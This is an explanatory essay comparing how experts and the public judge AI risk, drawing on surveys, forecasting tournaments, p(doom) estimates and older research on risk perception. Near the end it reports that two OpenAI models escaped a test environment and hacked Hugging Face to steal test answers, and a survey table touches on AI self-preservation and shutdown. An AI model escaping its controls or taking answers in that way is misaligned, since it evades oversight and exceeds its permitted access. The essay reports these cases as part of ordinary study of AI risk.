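Risk counted half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgment of a scenario, and a third as much in the experts' judgment. So if a scenario became one point more useful, it could also become two points riskier before the public liked it less than before, and three points riskier before experts did.

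Take an AI system that watches over elderly people at home and calls for help if they fall. Suppose everybody rates its usefulness one point above the middle of the scale and its risk 2.5 points above the middle, which is as high as the scale goes. If one point of usefulness adds one point to the verdict, and nothing else matters, the verdicts are

public: 1 − (1/2 × 2.5) = −0.25

experts: 1 − (1/3 × 2.5) ≈ +0.17.

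The public would be slightly against the system and the experts slightly in favour, even though they agree completely about what it does and how dangerous it is. More facts about falls or cameras wouldn't settle a disagreement like this.

Experts also saw less risk and more benefit than the public on average, so they had two reasons to be more positive. But even the public gave benefit twice the weight of risk, which suggests that people don't reject everything that frightens them.

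The weights describe how the ratings are related, but they don't prove that people add and subtract this way, since the affect heuristic could produce a similar pattern. The study is also better evidence about the overall pattern than about any one scenario, because each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, and only about 25 experts rated any given one.

On average, experts thought the scenarios were more likely than the public did, except for the most frightening ones. Petrova reports that the public took the possibility of a total loss of human control seriously and was deeply concerned about it, while experts considered such outcomes highly unlikely. Both groups saw criminal misuse of AI as a severe danger. The experts gave these answers in early 2023, when AI systems were far weaker than today's.

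### Experts expect more from AI, and sooner

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel that asks people for forecasts about AI rather than their feelings about it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the early results. The panel's experts are AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so the panel is one of the few sources that compare all three groups. Many of the public members had taken part in earlier research, so they may be more engaged than the average adult, even after the institute adjusts their answers to match the population.

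AI experts generally expect faster progress than the public does. In a 2025 round of forecasts that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises, experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public predicted 10%. Despite expecting more AI use, the median expert still expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by then.

The order was the same in the spring of 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's time horizon, this time at an 80% success rate, collected from 20 April to 11 May. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at that rate by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

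All three groups may have underestimated the pace of progress. When the round opened, the longest horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours, and they expected it to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. Before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December. If the horizon doubled every six months from there, it would reach eight hours around January 2027.

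Superforecasters also gave the earliest dates for AI to beat top human forecasters on a benchmark the institute runs. Their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of those who named an early date thought the milestone would mean little. They objected that the benchmark includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, where AI gains from access to data, and that so many systems take the test that one may pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to stress these objections, but they come from the forecasters' own written explanations.

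Experts also expect more impact from AI than the public does. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, experts averaged 8.06 in 2026 and the public averaged 7.25.

The experts expected more from AI than the public did, which on the whole made them more hopeful. Among the experts, 57.5% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. Most experts (58.3%) thought it would make people better at making difficult decisions, but only 36.9% of the public agreed. Similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships.

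The panel's best-known figure, 23%, is the average expert's forecast of the share of panelists who will say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress was the closest to what had happened, as the correction discussed under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* makes clear. Wladawsky-Berger reports it as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. However, a forecaster who was certain that progress would be borderline, and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid, would also answer 23%.

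### Large-scale harm short of extinction

On disasters, the panel's experts were more pessimistic than the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts, collected from 19 May to 10 June, of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

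This differs from Brauner and colleagues' finding that experts dismissed the most frightening scenarios. It is much easier to believe that AI will make an error in a power grid than that it will escape human control altogether, and the forecasters most often mentioned faulty infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes. An expert can expect accidents on that scale and still be calm about human survival.

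The same experts gave much lower estimates for a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity (more than 800 million people today) within five years. Their median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI develops.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

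"Slow" here means that AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. With rapid progress, these experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 was 15%, so they thought AI would account for most of the danger.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers from a different set of experts. It was a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see everyone else's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries took part in three rounds. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab, a safety organisation or a government agency, or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk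 or governance.

The study divided AI's dangers into 24 categories. The specialists estimated that 18 of them each had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and all 24 categories stayed at 5% or above.

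The study's threshold for "catastrophic" was fairly low, however. More than a million deaths would count, but so would more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a wave of fraud could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

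Even so, the specialists look more worried than the institute's panel. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031. The specialists gave a higher probability for one category alone, even though their deadline was sooner and their threshold for deaths was far higher. However, their threshold also counted intangible harms, which made it easier to reach in other ways.

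Selection probably explains some of this. Saeri and colleagues could track only some of their invitations, and 20% of those specialists took part. Other participants nominated themselves, and all of them gave probabilities only for the dangers they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than other experts. They didn't ask the public the same questions, so the study can't show whether the specialists are more worried than the public.

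### Extinction

The latest published results from the main survey of AI researchers are now three years old. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but it hadn't published the 2024 results by October 2025. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 published AI researchers took part, and 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

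The closest public polls use slightly different questions. In Coleman and colleagues' survey, the public's median estimate was 5% for extinction from any cause this century, so the part due to AI must be smaller. The earlier survey that Elsey and Moss describe had a median of about 15% for AI alone. Depending on the poll, the public's estimate is either lower than the researchers' or about three times as high.

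The researchers' question also had no deadline, and it included futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control. Both features should make their answers higher than they would be for a question about extinction this century. The recent American polls on fear of extinction don't help with the comparison, because they measure how many people are worried rather than how probable people think extinction is. The published surveys therefore don't show which group currently thinks extinction from AI is more likely.

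### What a single number hides

The researchers' median answer was 5%, but their answers varied widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the same 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

If 100 researchers all answer 5%, the median and mean are both 5%. If 60 answer 5% and 40 answer 33%, the median is still 5% but the mean rises to 16.2%, as in the real survey. A newspaper that printed only the median would report the same number in both cases, even though in the second case 40% of researchers thought the danger was over six times as great as the rest did.

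Kauk also put the question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published surveys, so their similar answers are not evidence that 10% is right. But someone who asks several chatbots could end up believing in a consensus that human experts have never had.

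A single answer also doesn't show how uncertain a person is. Saeri and colleagues therefore had each specialist divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A specialist who put all 100 points on level 3 would have the same average, 3, as one who put 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5. But the first sees no chance of catastrophe, while the second sees an even chance. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from this uncertainty within each expert, and the other half from disagreement between experts.

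Experts' risk estimates are also hard to compare because they can refer to different outcomes and periods. People in the field often quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI will end in disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of control or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard way to calculate the probability. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives two recent examples. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, provided there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

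The 70% estimate is conditional, so a person could hold it and still have a much lower overall estimate than Irving's, even though 70% sounds more alarming. If they also thought it 90% likely that governments would step in and remove the danger completely, their overall estimate would be 7%.

Some critics object to giving any probability for AI doom. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, records two speakers who held that a valid probability needs earlier cases and a known mechanism, and that AI doom has neither. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection. This is a good reason not to treat an estimate such as 5% as a measurement, but the estimates still show how widely researchers disagree, with some putting the risk at zero and others at 70%. The remedy is to publish the full range of estimates, with the deadline and definition each one uses.

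### The gap, question by question

The last column below compares worry where a survey measured it, and forecasts or verdicts on AI where it did not.

| Question | Survey and date of answers | Public | Experts | Who is more worried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, 2024 | 51% | 15% | Public |
| Highly concerned about job loss | Pew, 2024 | 56% | 25% | Public |
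| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | Pew, 2024 | 43% | 15% | Public |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | Pew, 2024 | 66% | 70% | About equal |
| Highly concerned about bias | Pew, 2024 | 55% | 55% | Equal |
| Weight of personal risk compared with benefit | Brauner and colleagues, early 2023 | One half | One third | Public |
| AI's present effect on society is negative | Loakman and Lin, 2025 | 83% | 46% | Public |
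| AI will make people worse at forming relationships | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 66.7% | 68.4% | About equal |
| Chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | 35% | 62% | Experts |
| Chance of human extinction | Coleman and colleagues for the public; AI Impacts, 2023, for experts | 5%, any cause, this century | 5%, AI only, no deadline, includes permanent loss of control | Unclear |

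## Why experts and the public disagree, and when to trust either

Experts may worry less than the public about AI and jobs because they know more about AI, or because the two groups count different things as harm. Other possible explanations are that experts gain from AI, entered the field because they liked it, or have less to lose. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
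|---|---|
| Experts know more | Experts' forecasts are more accurate, and the gap shrinks as the public learns the facts |
| The two groups count different things as harm | The gap remains after both accept the same facts |
| Experts gain from AI, or chose the field because they liked it | The people with most to gain are the calmest, and few insiders raise the alarm |
| Experts would bear smaller losses | The gap is wide for job loss and narrow for harms that would hit everyone |

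Little of the evidence on why experts and the public disagree is about AI, because AI is so new. But psychologists and legal scholars have argued for decades over whether differences in knowledge or values explain the disagreement about nuclear power and chemicals.

### Radon, pesticides and "rival rationality"

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's health worries with those of its own experts (Sunstein, *The Laws of Fear*, 2001). The public's top five included radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts considered a high concern. The public put indoor air pollution and radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, at the bottom of its list, while the experts ranked both high.

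The psychologist Paul Slovic, who helped develop the ratings of dread and unfamiliarity, thought that much of this disagreement was about values. Experts mostly judge a risk by its expected deaths. Other people also care whether those exposed chose the risk, whether they can control it, whether it falls unfairly on some of them, and whether it could kill many at once. Someone who knows that radon kills more people than nuclear accidents may still object more to a reactor, because householders can ventilate a house but can do little about a reactor built nearby. Slovic called this a "rival rationality" and wanted experts and the public to respect each other's reasoning. AI could divide people in the same way. An economist who expects it to eliminate 1% of jobs may consider that a small loss, while a typist may object that nobody asked the people in those jobs.

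Sunstein, a legal scholar, agreed that these values matter but doubted that they explained most of the disagreement. People hadn't brought up dread or control themselves but had rated hazards on scales that researchers gave them. Someone who wrongly believed that pesticides kill huge numbers of people would probably rate them as dreadful and uncontrollable too, so high ratings would accompany fear even if the fear came from a mistake about the numbers. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th. These values don't obviously separate the two, and a more plausible explanation is that people thought smoking killed many more.

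Laypeople do make mistakes about risk. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared toxicologists' views about chemicals with the public's. According to Sunstein, ordinary people tended to agree that no level of exposure to a cancer-causing agent is safe, and that anyone exposed to one is likely to get cancer. Most toxicologists disagreed with both statements. Many people seemed to sort chemicals into safe and dangerous ones, although the danger depends on the dose.

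Sunstein also thought that people often notice a risk but not the drawbacks of removing it. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts considered the danger small, and turned against the idea when the work closed schools for weeks. Sunstein concluded that the parents had begun to think more like experts. But they may have judged the danger as before and decided that removing the asbestos wasn't worth the disruption. Support for AI rules could be just as sensitive to drawbacks. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted safety standards even if the standards slowed development, but being asked about slower development doesn't make people picture losing a tool they use every day.

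Sunstein proposed settling the matter by asking people how many deaths they expect from each hazard. If their guesses were accurate and they still disagreed with the experts, values would be the likely cause. Slovic's own data showed large errors, but he hadn't worked out how much of the disagreement they explained. Sunstein's verdict was therefore mixed. He thought governments should usually follow the evidence over public fears, but called experts who count only lives "genuinely obtuse", because it is reasonable to care more about dangers that are hard to avoid or fall mainly on children.

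In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues answered that people who argue about risk are also arguing about whose vision of society the law should endorse, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. They granted that hiding it might keep a divisive fight out of the law. For AI, the best evidence that experts and the public differ in values is Brauner and colleagues' finding that the public gives risk more weight relative to benefit than experts do.

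### Whether experts are more accurate

Sunstein assumed that experts know the facts better. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently, let alone more accurately. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) explains that most of these studies never checked whether anyone's answers were correct. None had matched the groups for age, sex or education.

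A later study of the millennium bug, a fault that people feared would crash computers in the year 2000, shows why it matters to match experts and laypeople on traits such as sex. Men made up 93% of its computer experts but 63% of its laypeople. Suppose expertise makes no difference, and men rate the danger at 3 out of 7 while women rate it at 5. The experts' average would be 3.14 and the laypeople's 3.74, so the experts would look calmer only because more of them were men.

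Pew's comparison of AI experts with the public has the same problem. Most AI researchers are men, and *What Do You Think About AI?* in Communications of the ACM reports that men were more positive about AI in both groups. But sex can't explain the whole gap. If Pew's experts had all been men who shared other men's views, 15% of men and 87% of women in the public would have been more concerned than excited, which isn't plausible.

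Researchers have rarely tested directly whether experts judge risks more accurately than laypeople. In one early study, 15 experts came closer than laypeople to the true number of deaths from various hazards. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) later compared insurance underwriters, who assess risks for a living, with university students. The underwriters did only modestly better, and both groups were fairly good at ranking lethal events by likelihood.

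Thomson and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison between 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all Turkish men who had gone through the same military schools. Each man rated the danger of 13 kinds of incident, such as a bird strike or a loss of power, from 0 to 100. The experienced pilots' ratings matched the true frequencies better. The trainees saw significantly more danger in five of the incidents, including lightning strikes, which they rated at 69 and the experienced pilots rated at 49. Pilots with more flying hours also chose riskier options in imagined situations, possibly out of overconfidence. Experience may have taught them more about the danger but made them too willing to accept it.

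The choice of pilots followed a theory by Fergus Bolger and George Wright, who argued in 1994 that experts judge well when a question resembles their daily work and they can learn from reliable data and feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, because they soon find out whether it rained. When neither condition holds, professionals will probably do no better than novices. A machine-learning researcher who forecasts next year's test scores is in a roughly similar position to a weather forecaster. The same researcher has no professional practice at forecasting unemployment, and nobody can get feedback on forecasts of human extinction.

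### Where the experts split

Toxicologists disagreed with each other as well as with the public. Neil and colleagues found them sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. According to Sunstein, toxicologists employed by industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities, although toxicologists differed much less from each other than from the public.

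AI experts disagree more about extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of AI doom from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, so a difference in technical knowledge can't explain much of their disagreement.

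*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers, graduate students and professionals in machine learning, about one in ten of those invited. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. In the statements, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

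| Average agreement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
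| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concludes that the experts see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The averages suggest a narrower disagreement. All three groups leaned slightly towards thinking that advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they differed much more over whether people could still switch it off. At least 20% of all participants thought both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that the risks were overstated, since 77% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second.

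Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. One of these is "instrumental convergence", the idea that an intelligent system will pursue some aims, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, were less likely to think that people can always turn AI off. Only 15% of them thought so, compared with 41% of those who didn't know about it.

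The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the contrast suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it explained about 5% of the variation (0.23² ≈ 0.05). People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. There were probably only seven safety researchers, because each of their averages is a whole number divided by seven, and most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read, three of them warnings about technology. No text clearly changed participants' views more than the others, but with about 20 people per text, the survey could have detected only a large effect.

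Field attributes experts' scepticism about AI's dangers to a lack of knowledge, and AI researchers tend to explain public distrust of AI the same way. In a University College London survey described in Communications of the ACM, researchers attributed the distrust to people's poor understanding of AI. Field's explanation implies that knowing more would make people more worried, while the researchers' explanation implies that it would make them less worried. Both could be right if learning how the models work reassures people and learning the arguments about their dangers alarms them.

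### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, according to Williams. College graduates answered some of the same questions in a separate survey. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

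Longterm Wiki reports that the institute's median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and that the two groups' estimates converged very little after the debates.

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists had been almost equally accurate overall. The members of the public did far worse, and their accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is the best evidence that experts know more. But individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than simply predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, so the public may have scored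 worse mainly because they expected too much to happen.

Both groups badly underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more.

| Average probability given to what happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
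| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A standard way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave. For the MATH score, the specialists' probability was 2.3 times the superforecasters'. The same improvement in language models drove all four results, so the questions were far from independent. Treating the four as a single result favours the specialists by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the questions were independent, would give about 65 to 1.

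Specialists may deserve less credit for their AI forecasts, because they may generally expect their own field to advance quickly, which helped them on AI. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where both groups expected too much. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million.

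People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relationship to their views on extinction, so it can't show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth. The errors on AI progress are more relevant, because experts give higher estimates of catastrophe when they assume faster progress. If the superforecasters had foreseen in 2022 how fast AI would progress, they might well have given a figure above 0.38%.

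### Warnings from inside the industry

If experts were calm because they profit from AI, those working in industry should be calmer than academics. In Field's survey, industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but only about 14 of them took part, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. A copy of the signatory list made that day had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). Boaz Barak, who had told young readers that they would be OK, also signed. His signature is consistent with his view that companies and governments should worry even if individuals shouldn't.

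As The Decoder points out, the signatories wanted the ability to brake AI development if necessary, not a pause. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools for doing so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gives the usual reason for involving the government, that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals.

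The letter is evidence against the simplest form of the interest explanation, that a stake in AI stops people from admitting the danger. But nobody gave up pay or delayed a product by signing, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so most employees were hardly defying their bosses. A company that fears its rivals might also welcome a way to slow all of them at once. However, 267 people signed anonymously, and some of them may have expected to suffer for signing. We can't tell from the list what a typical employee thinks, because people who disagreed didn't sign.

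Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Jacob Coxon in September 2026 after Coxon resigned. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also said current risks are low. The two statements are consistent because the danger he describes comes from future systems. A 10% chance over ten years would average about 1% a year, but Hubinger presumably expects most of the risk in the later years.

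A wish to protect Anthropic's profits doesn't easily explain this estimate. Career choice is a more plausible influence, since someone who thought extinction impossible would probably not have become a safety researcher. Such selection can create large differences between groups without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 900 of 1,000 students expect AI to turn out well and 100 expect disaster. If half of the hopeful students and a fifth of the pessimistic ones become AI researchers, 450 of the 470 researchers, or 96%, will be hopeful. If 1% of the hopeful students and 40% of the pessimistic ones go into AI safety, 40 of the 49 safety researchers, or 82%, will expect disaster.

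People in each field then talk mostly to one another, and Sunstein describes extensive evidence that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they move further in the direction they already leaned. Selection could explain both the optimism of AI researchers and the alarm of safety researchers, whereas money explains only the optimism. To test the selection explanation, a researcher would have to ask students what they expect from AI before they choose a career.

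### Unequal losses, and how the explanations combine

AI experts and the public were 31 points apart on job loss in Pew's survey, but only 4 points apart on false information, which can mislead anyone. We would expect this pattern if experts worry less because they have less to lose. Similarly, in a survey of 3,513 British adults described in Communications of the ACM, Black and Asian people were much more concerned than others about facial recognition in policing, which affects them more.

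Unequal losses can't explain differences in forecasts, though, because how much a person would lose from an event doesn't change how likely it is. For example, experts thought a deadly or very costly AI event was much more likely than the public did. Differences in knowledge could explain that gap, and so could selection, if people who expect AI to have large effects of every kind are more likely to study it.

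All four explanations can be true together, and some are hard to separate. A researcher with shares in an AI company gains from the technology and would also cope better with unemployment than a clerk would, so comparing researchers with clerks can't show which advantage makes the researcher calm. A better comparison would include tenured academics who own no AI shares, since they have safe jobs but little to gain. Knowledge and financial interest also go together, because AI companies employ many of the people who know the newest models best. The explanations conflict only when somebody claims that one of them accounts for the whole gap. If ignorance did, the public would agree with the experts as soon as it learned the facts, whatever its values.

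### When to defer to a group

The best reason to trust a group is that it has been right about similar questions. Specialists and superforecasters both have a much better record than the public on events a few years away, and specialists have a better record than superforecasters on AI's abilities. Nobody has a record on extinction, and these records offer little evidence about employment because the four AI results were all test scores or contest results.

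Agreement within a group is evidence for a view if the members reached it separately. In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because some of their errors cancelled out. But if a hundred researchers believe something because they all trust the same colleague, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the colleague's opinion alone. When experts' estimates range from 0% to almost 100%, the answer a reader gets by following one expert depends on which expert they choose.

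A group that finds out about its mistakes can correct them. Superforecasters seem to have corrected theirs, since by the spring of 2026 they expected faster progress on software tasks than the experts did. Rare disasters provide less feedback, but the Turkish pilots still learned from them because a committee investigated each accident and sent a report to every unit.

People could now study AI incidents in the same way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test, as Nolan reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach led the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Detailed reports on such cases would show researchers how models escape their controls,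 but not how likely a model is to kill everyone.

Expertise can't settle which losses are acceptable. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. It would shorten the average wait by an hour but miss three more serious cases in every 10,000 patients. Doctors and engineers can measure both figures, and if patients believe the number of extra missed cases is 300, someone should correct them. If patients hear the right number and still reject the system, they are weighing the losses differently from the engineers, who have no special authority to overrule them.

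No group has a track record of predicting extinction or feedback to learn from, and the experts disagree, so it makes more sense to consider the whole range of estimates than to adopt any one group's. Hubinger is probably better placed than a bus driver to estimate the risk, but both would bear the loss, so the bus driver has an equal right to a say in whether the risk is worth taking.
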